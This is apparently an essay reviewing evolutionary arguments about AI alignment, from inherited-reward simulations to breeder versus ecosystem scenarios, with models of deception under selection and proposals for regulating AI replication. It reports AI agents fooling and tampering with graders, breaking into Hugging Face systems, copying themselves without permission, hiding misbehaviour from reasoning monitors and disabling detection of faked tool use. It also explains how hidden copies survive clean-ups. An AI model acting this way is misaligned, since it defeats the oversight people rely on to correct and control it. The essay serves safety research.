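*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope goes too far in saying that forecasts about AI should not cite evolution at all. A case can still be evidence about others after we explain how it came about. Otherwise we would have to give up most arguments from past cases, since the causes never match exactly. This seems right, but it supports using the human case only as weak evidence.

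A stronger reply is that changing the weights directly is not the same as choosing an aim. Suppose two networks give identical answers to every training question, one because it aims to help people and the other because it aims to win their approval. They get the same score, so which one training produces depends on other things, such as which is easier to reach from the starting weights. The human values in the training text make both aims available to the network.

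Pope and Yudkowsky both think that training a system on an objective almost never makes it aim at that objective. GPT models, for instance, predict text extremely well, but when a prompt offers them influence over their future training data, they do not simply pick the text that is easiest to predict. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about whether developers can control which aims a system acquires instead. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, the optimistic character replies that developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. That is good evidence about performance but weaker evidence about aims, because a system with the wrong aim may perform just as well until its circumstances change.

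### Whether humans are a failure at all

*Evolution Solved Alignment* disputes the claim that humans fail to pursue what evolution selected them for. Measured by the number of copies of their genes, humans are a huge success, with more than 10,000 times as many as one would expect of a typical great ape. The essay also argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of other intelligent species that had died out, and we don't.

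One reader replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose carriers of a gene have 5% more offspring than everyone else, but the gene also reduces everyone's offspring as it spreads, by 10% once the whole population has it. The gene still takes over, and the population then has 0.945 times as many offspring as before (1.05 × 0.9). By the relative standard, people who could raise many children but choose to have one or two are failing. The essayist answered that the choice of standard doesn't affect the main point, because the outcome people fear from AI is extinction, and humans are nowhere near that.

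The size of the human population is a good argument against the view that agents whose aims differ from what they were selected for must quickly do badly by the selection measure. It doesn't show that human aims match what evolution selected for. The absence of ruins left by other species proves little, since there would also be none if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build anything. Most people are glad to want more from life than descendants, but a developer is in the position of the selection process rather than the people it produced.

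### Agents that inherit a reward

Simulations can test this more directly, because researchers know what they selected for and can see what the agents inherit. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman described a simulated world whose agents each had two small neural networks. The evaluation network, which stayed fixed for life, used what the agent sensed to rate how good its situation was with a single number. The action network, which chose the agent's movements, started with inherited weights and then learned. A movement became more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rose after it, and less likely if the evaluation fell. This rule did not include survival or offspring, so an agent that inherited a high evaluation of carnivores would learn to approach them and would probably leave few descendants.

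Ackley and Littman reported that populations which both evolved and learned outlived the others, but they published no statistical tests and left out many details. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt Ackley and Littman's world as a grid of 100 by 100 squares with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. They also tested agents that used two adjustable if-then rules in place of each neural network. They ran each version 4,000 times and measured how many steps passed before the last agent died, stopping any run that reached 2,000 steps.

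| | Average survival, networks | Average survival, rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither (fixed random weights) | 905 | – |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps, longer than networks that evolved without learning. Adding learning to evolution increased the networks' survival by 29%, while adding evolution to learning increased it by only 6%. The short runs probably explain much of this, since they allowed few generations of selection.

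These figures measure how well the populations survived, not what the agents were pursuing. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe each agent as internally maximizing its expected survival, but the learning rule responds only to changes in the agent's own evaluation. To find out what the evaluations rated highly, someone would have to examine them or move the agents to a world where, say, the plants were poisonous.

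Other studies also separate inherited rewards from learned behaviour. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that an animal's inborn ways of judging its actions, such as pain, have to evolve together with its behaviour. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), simulated animals inherit the weights of their rewards and learn to move by reinforcement learning.

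In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) looked for the inner reward that gives a learning agent the highest fitness. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps in a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from one lifetime to the next. Fitness rose by one for every step the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned on average about ten steps after a drink.

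The researchers tested 3,240 inner rewards, each of which assigned a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. These are the values of the best one.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the rewards it received while hungry mattered most. In that state, the best reward function penalized thirst by 0.04, even though thirst is not part of the definition of fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on hunger alone also penalized thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but did not eat often enough.

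A penalty for thirst helps because it gives the agent immediate feedback, whereas the benefit of drinking comes only after the agent walks back to the food. Singh and colleagues note that their learning method would eventually find the best behaviour for any reward. An agent rewarded only for eating should therefore also learn to drink, if it lived long enough. So the best inner reward depends on the learner's limits, and a designer with a better learning method may be able to use a reward closer to the real goal.

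In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of the 54,000 rewards tested made opening a box rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, then began eating as soon as food appeared. An observer who saw only the first half would not have guessed that the reward had been selected for how much food the agents ate. If food had never appeared, the agents would have kept opening boxes.

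Singh's team tested every reward on a list rather than evolving them, so the experiments show which inner rewards selection would favour but not how easily evolution would find them. They also show that a difference between an agent's reward and its fitness need not be a defect, since selection can favour the difference when it improves fitness.

### Evolving a program or a learner

Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes a similar change in the history of animals. Early evolution produced fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light. Later it produced drives such as hunger, and animals worked out for themselves how to satisfy them, for example by taking cheese from a fridge.

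A designer who evolves a fixed program tests the same behaviour that people will later use. The program may fail in new conditions, as Thompson's circuit did when the temperature changed, but it will not discover new ways to satisfy an old reward. A learning agent can, because what it learns depends on its surroundings as well as its inherited reward and learning method, and the surroundings in use differ from those in the test.

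Pope's objection therefore offers little reassurance about evolving learning agents. He says a developer could repeat what happened with humans only by building a learner whose own objective leaves out what people value, giving it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and never intervening while it learns. He thinks no sensible developer would do this. But developers who evolve learning agents normally select an inner reward by its results and don't intervene until the agent has been scored. The agent's learning also gets more optimization than the outer process, though the imbalance is smaller than in the human case, at 75,000 learning steps per lifetime in the food and water experiment. The human case is thus a better guide to evolved learners than to language models trained by gradients. Fine-tuning a language model with evolution strategies is more like gradient-based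 training in this respect, because it changes the weights directly.

Designers have options that natural selection lacks. They can test agents in places where behavior that earns the inner reward doesn't serve the goal, such as a room with a swinging door, provided they wait long enough for the robot to discover the door. They can correct an agent while it is learning. They can also read the inner reward if it is as simple as four numbers, though this is much harder when the reward is a neural network.

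Designers can also switch off learning once selection is over, so that agents keep behaving as they did in testing. But the agents then lose the main advantage of learning, which is the ability to adapt to new surroundings. In a new grid, an agent that could no longer learn would keep walking to the corner where the water used to be.

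## Controlled breeding and open competition among AI systems

Designers can correct an evolved agent, or refuse to copy it, only while they control which agents reproduce. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026) distinguishes two possible futures of AI evolution by whether people keep that control. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves, and survival in an open environment determines what spreads.

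AlphaEvolve's programs evolve in a breeder scenario, while Tierra's parasites evolved in an ecosystem scenario confined to a computer. Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, is moving towards an ecosystem scenario. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, pointing out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right by the definition. However much the agents rewrote themselves, they remained in a breeder scenario because they could not alter the rule for choosing parents.

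Control can also be partial. People feed house cats, but most cats choose their own mates, so biologists often call their domestication incomplete. Similarly, a company that publishes the weights of a model it bred no longer decides who copies or changes the model.

### Competition as the selector

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued in five steps that competition could produce selfish AI even though people build it.

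1. Natural selection acts on anything that varies, resembles its predecessors and spreads at a rate that depends on its traits.
2. AI systems will meet these conditions, because companies will build many kinds, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken people's efforts to select for anything else.
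5. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

"Selfish" here means that a system behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has every option the first has and more, so it will generally earn more, and other companies will copy it. Competition can also reduce supervision. If an AI has produced good advertisements for a year, its owner may stop checking them, and companies that still pay for checks will have higher costs.

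Hendrycks also expects this evolution to be fast, with perhaps millions or billions of AI generations in a human lifetime. AI systems would have to design and release their successors without waiting for people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) estimate that one cycle of training and release takes three months to a year, which gives only 80 to 320 generations in 80 years.

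### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions in the first step of his argument, but breeding lapdogs meets them too. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. The evidence that natural selection favours selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses the survivors. Hendrycks therefore uses a broad sense of "natural selection" to show that it applies to AI and a narrower one to predict what it will produce.

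This objection to the third step is sound, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth. For the argument to hold, competition would have to take the choice away from people or lead them to choose badly.

Boudry and Friederich also treat evolution as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In a typical Darwinian population, offspring differ from their parents by small, undirected changes, and traits pass only from parent to offspring. AI engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival companies. Most importantly, they use some foresight in choosing what to keep. By this standard, a search that mutates programs at random is still domesticated if people decide what survives.

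Competition does not always reduce safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records because passengers care about them, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI can fail in many more ways than an aircraft and that engineers understand it much less. They reply that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding genes. This is only partly reassuring, since they also mention that breeders often produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

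They also warn that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI weapons for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction, much as some people breed fighting dogs. Their argument shows that breeders can produce docile AI if they want docility and can recognise it. Belyaev's fox experiment supports this, because his team could see how each fox reacted to people.

### Three ways breeding could fail

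According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely but doubt that it is enough.

A breeder of AI systems sees only their behaviour. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that tests of increasingly complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic" and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses. A test of 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of finding no failures, but 100 million uses after release would produce about 100. A 95% chance of finding at least one failure would require about three million tests. These figures assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

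Breeding AI systems to be unselfish may fail if they can tell when people are selecting them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Ofria's organisms in Avida, which evolved to reproduce more slowly only during his test, show that deceptive behavior can build up this way without any intention to hide. Ofria noticed only because he could measure reproduction outside the test.

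Selection for intelligence could also weaken human control of AI systems. Cattle breeders select for traits such as milk yield, which do not help cattle escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely because people have more cognitive ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, states that this selection will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

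Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess programs for ability for decades. The programs now far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control. He concludes that a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that an AI system can be very good at one task without having any urge to escape. But it is a poor guide to general agents, because a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. Boudry and Friederich themselves make this point, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that do have such a conception. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the live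 systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents could have done this without wanting power, but they were much harder to control than a chess program.

The third concern is that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then favour versions that keep people online, and criminals may favour versions that evade filters. Boudry replies that this is breeding by many people, not blind selection. Thousands of independent breeders produced the old varieties of crops and dogs, which diverged because the breeders wanted different things. He therefore thinks many breeders make it less likely that all AI will become selfish in the same way.

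Boudry is right that these selectors have purposes, but different purposes can favour the same trait. A spammer, a fraudster and a propagandist all benefit from an AI that is hard to detect and remove, even though none of them wants an AI that resists people in general. Boudry accepts that such breeding can do serious harm, as tobacco companies did when they made cigarettes more addictive.

### What happens if control is lost

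Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably reproduce in the wild eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that this would be dangerous, but in a PNAS commentary of July 2026 he said they overstate how close it is. They replied that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission in tests.

Domestication is reversible. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, reports that domesticated organisms have gone feral even though domestication can leave them less able to thrive in nature. But one reader of Boudry's essay remarked that feral dogs are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. AI systems that escaped might likewise stay docile until selection changed them.

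Attempts to remove them would be part of that selection. Suppose one copy in 10,000 is good at hiding. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, and the survivors multiply to fill the space. Hidden copies make up about 0.5% of the population after one clean-up, 20% after two and 93% after three. Müller and colleagues compare this to the way antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. AI could adapt faster than bacteria if, as Open Forum describes, a language model worked out what it needed to do to survive and then found code to do it.

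Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins. Antivirus companies have kept up with computer viruses for decades, and docile AI systems could help hunt feral ones. But Boudry and Friederich say that most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of variation. People write the new versions, so the record of antivirus software is weak evidence about an opponent that evolves by itself.

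### A model of AI systems that design their successors

The dispute so far depends heavily on comparisons with animals. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) instead uses a mathematical model in which people control reproduction but the AI systems control variation.

1. Evolution starts with one program, the root of a tree. The branches from each program lead to the successors it might design, and no line of descent ever returns to an earlier design.
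2. Each program has a fixed probability of designing each possible successor. People cannot change these probabilities.
3. People choose each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing they give to its successors.
4. In each generation, the amount of computing devoted to a program is multiplied by its fitness and divided among its successors according to their probabilities.

What matters in the long run is a quantity that Harris calls the lineage exponent. If *Fₛ* is the average fitness of a program's descendants after *s* generations, with *F*₀ the program's own fitness, the exponent is the value that

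(*F*₀ × *F*₁ × … × *F*ₜ₋₁)^(1/*t*)

approaches as *t* grows, when it settles down at all. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After three generations A's line has grown to 3 units of computing and B's to 4, and B's line then doubles every generation. The exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B. Selection therefore ends up favouring programs that design good successors, even if their own scores are poor.

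Average fitness does not necessarily rise when programs design their own successors. In a natural population with no mutation, it cannot fall, because fitter variants replace less fit ones. But a program can design a successor that is less fit than itself. If every program designs just one successor and each is half as fit as the last, fitness falls towards zero. Selection cannot prevent this because there are no alternatives to select from.

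Harris proves that fitness reaches its maximum if there is an upper limit on the fitness that programs can reach and a condition called η-locking holds. Under η-locking, every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only more copies of itself.

Suppose that limit is 2 and η is 10%. The unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their successors to locking in each generation, so as a group they cannot grow by more than a factor of 1.8 per generation. Locked copies with a fitness of 1.9 grow faster than that, and faster than any less fit locked copies, so they eventually crowd out both. The same reasoning works for any fitness just below 2, so average fitness approaches 2. The weaker condition that each program has some fixed chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself does not guarantee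 this, because average fitness can keep fluctuating.

Locking resembles keeping an archive of good designs, but locked copies take over nearly the whole population, so almost all the systems have stopped improving themselves. The theorem also does not establish how long this takes. High average fitness does little to ensure safety if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

### When deceiving the evaluator pays

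In the same model, Harris considers the case where people judge AI systems partly by impressions that the systems can manipulate. Fitness is then the sum of real capability and deception, which successors inherit independently. Harris proves that, under η-locking and with an upper limit on fitness, selection drives both parts to their highest reachable values.

Suppose the most capable systems earn 10 units of computing for their successors if they are honest and 13 if they deceive their evaluators. The deceptive kind grows 1.3 times as fast. If it starts as one system in a thousand, it makes up half the population after about 26 generations. Evaluation results would improve throughout, because the deception inflates them.

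The result holds only if deceivers face no penalty. Boudry argues that in practice they do, since companies retrain models that they catch deceiving people. If a company deletes every deceiver it catches, the deceptive kind in this example earns an average of 13 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance of getting caught. Deception loses its advantage once *q* exceeds 3/13, or about 23%. Below that rate it still spreads, and whatever the rate, the deceivers that people catch least often leave the most successors.

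Lo and Zhao conclude that when evaluation is imperfect, selection favours real compliance only if penalties are strong enough to discourage selfish behaviour but not so strong that faking compliance or evading control works better than complying. They cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in the models' written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

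### Selecting on objective tasks only

As a remedy, Harris suggests basing reproduction on well-defined tasks that a computer can score without human judgement, so that a system would gain nothing by impressing people. Harris accepts that a system could still score well without doing what its designers wanted.

The proposal removes one reason for deception to spread, which is worth doing where possible. It suits tasks like multiplying matrices, where the score measures nearly everything people want. But automatic tests can also favour systems that behave differently when tested, as Ofria's did without any human judgement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the descendant that disabled the detection of faked tool use also fooled a program, not a person.

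Second, nobody has an objective score for honesty or docility. If developers select only on tasks that a computer can mark, they select for capability, and honesty and docility change only by chance or through their correlation with capability. Muir's hens became safer to house together only after he measured survival in groups. A developer who wants docile AI therefore has to measure docility, and human judgement may be part of the best test available. People could still use that test to reject systems, provided they also had evidence from outside it, as Ofria eventually did.

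Harris's conclusions are provisional because the model's programs cannot communicate, combine their code or change their designs in response to people. Real systems can do all three, and communicating and changing their designs in response to people would probably make deception easier.

### When selection favours helping people

Lo and Zhao's model covers a case between breeding and open competition, in which people do not decide which AI systems reproduce but can help some more than others. Each copy of an AI system either uses a fraction *c* of its resources for a service to people or uses everything for its own reproduction. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned, whatever the reason for it.

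Selection favours alignment only if people give more help to the AI systems that helped them. If AI services make people richer and people then support all AI systems equally, selfish systems get that support without giving anything up to help people.

That help matters most after a disaster. In each generation there is a probability *p* of a shock, such as a fault in shared software or a power failure, that hits every copy in a lineage at once. People then restore aligned copies with probability *s* and selfish ones with probability 1 − *s*. Copies may also be able to restore themselves, with a capacity *k* times as large as what people provide. If people give no other rewards and *s* is above one half, the share of aligned behaviour that grows fastest in the long run is

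*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *k*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative and one if it is above one. The table shows some results for a 2% chance of a shock and a service that takes 10% of a copy's resources.

| How often people restore the right kind (*s*) | Self-restoration relative to human help (*k*) | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
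| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

Aligned copies protect a lineage against shocks. In the first row, a lineage with no aligned copies would die out at the first shock, but shocks are rare, so a lineage does best with only a few. This protection loses its value if people often restore the wrong copies or if the AI can recover by itself.

Regular rewards work much better than rescue alone. Selection favours full alignment if (2*s* − 1) × *B* is at least *c*, where *s* is the accuracy, *B* is the reward in normal times, and *c* is the amount the service takes, with *B* and *c* measured as shares of a copy's usual resources. With 90% accuracy and a service that takes 10% of those resources, a reward of 12.5% is enough.

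Lo and Zhao also find several ways alignment can disappear. If self-restoration protects a system more than helping people does for the same resources, selection abruptly switches to favoring self-restoration. A growing AI population can spread limited human help too thinly. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. If people establish alignment by restricting which systems can run, it gradually erodes after the restrictions end unless people keep rewarding it.

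Even when some alignment lasts, it may be too little for people to survive. The model assumes that selfish AI activity harms people more as AI becomes more common, so 20% alignment could be far from enough. AI that cannot recover without people is safer in this respect, because it declines when they do. These results depend on simple assumptions about how AI affects the size of the human population, and are better for comparing incentives than for forecasting. They suggest that people should reward good behaviour while AI systems still depend on people.

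### Proposals to control reproduction

Müller and colleagues want regulators to restrict replication, track variants of AI models as if they were genetic material, and change selection pressures so that they do not favor deception. Szathmáry's institute goes further in its announcement, calling for central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Control would need to be complete because partial control selects for whatever escapes it, as the calculation about hidden copies shows. But complete control is probably unachievable while anyone can download and modify capable models.

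In a July 2026 letter in PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh object that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that checks an AI system, including the tools and software around the model, for five properties.

- It can copy itself or start new instances without people.
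- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist and pass to later versions.
- It has a source of variation, such as rewriting its own code or merging models.
- Something selects among the versions, such as test scores, sales, user engagement or success at evading removal.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser, a cloud account or a robot.

The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has inheritance, variation and selection, but its agents cannot start new instances on their own. Comparing the system with the list therefore shows what would have to change for it to move towards an ecosystem scenario. A conventional capability test would not show this, because a fairly weak system could have all five properties and a very strong one could have none.

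Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and model merges. Before release, a system would have to meet conditions such as being unable to obtain cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised. Developers would have to be able to revoke each variant and test in advance that it shuts down when told to, even in unfamiliar conditions.

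Most of these conditions are easier to check than whether a system has good intentions. However, they are mainly prohibitions, and the letter gives no threshold for how much persistence or variation is too much. Shutdown tests, like any behavioural test, can miss rare failures. The limits on computing and deployment are more dependable because they do not require the system to cooperate. But they bind only the people who run the system, so regulators would have to apply them before a model's weights are published.
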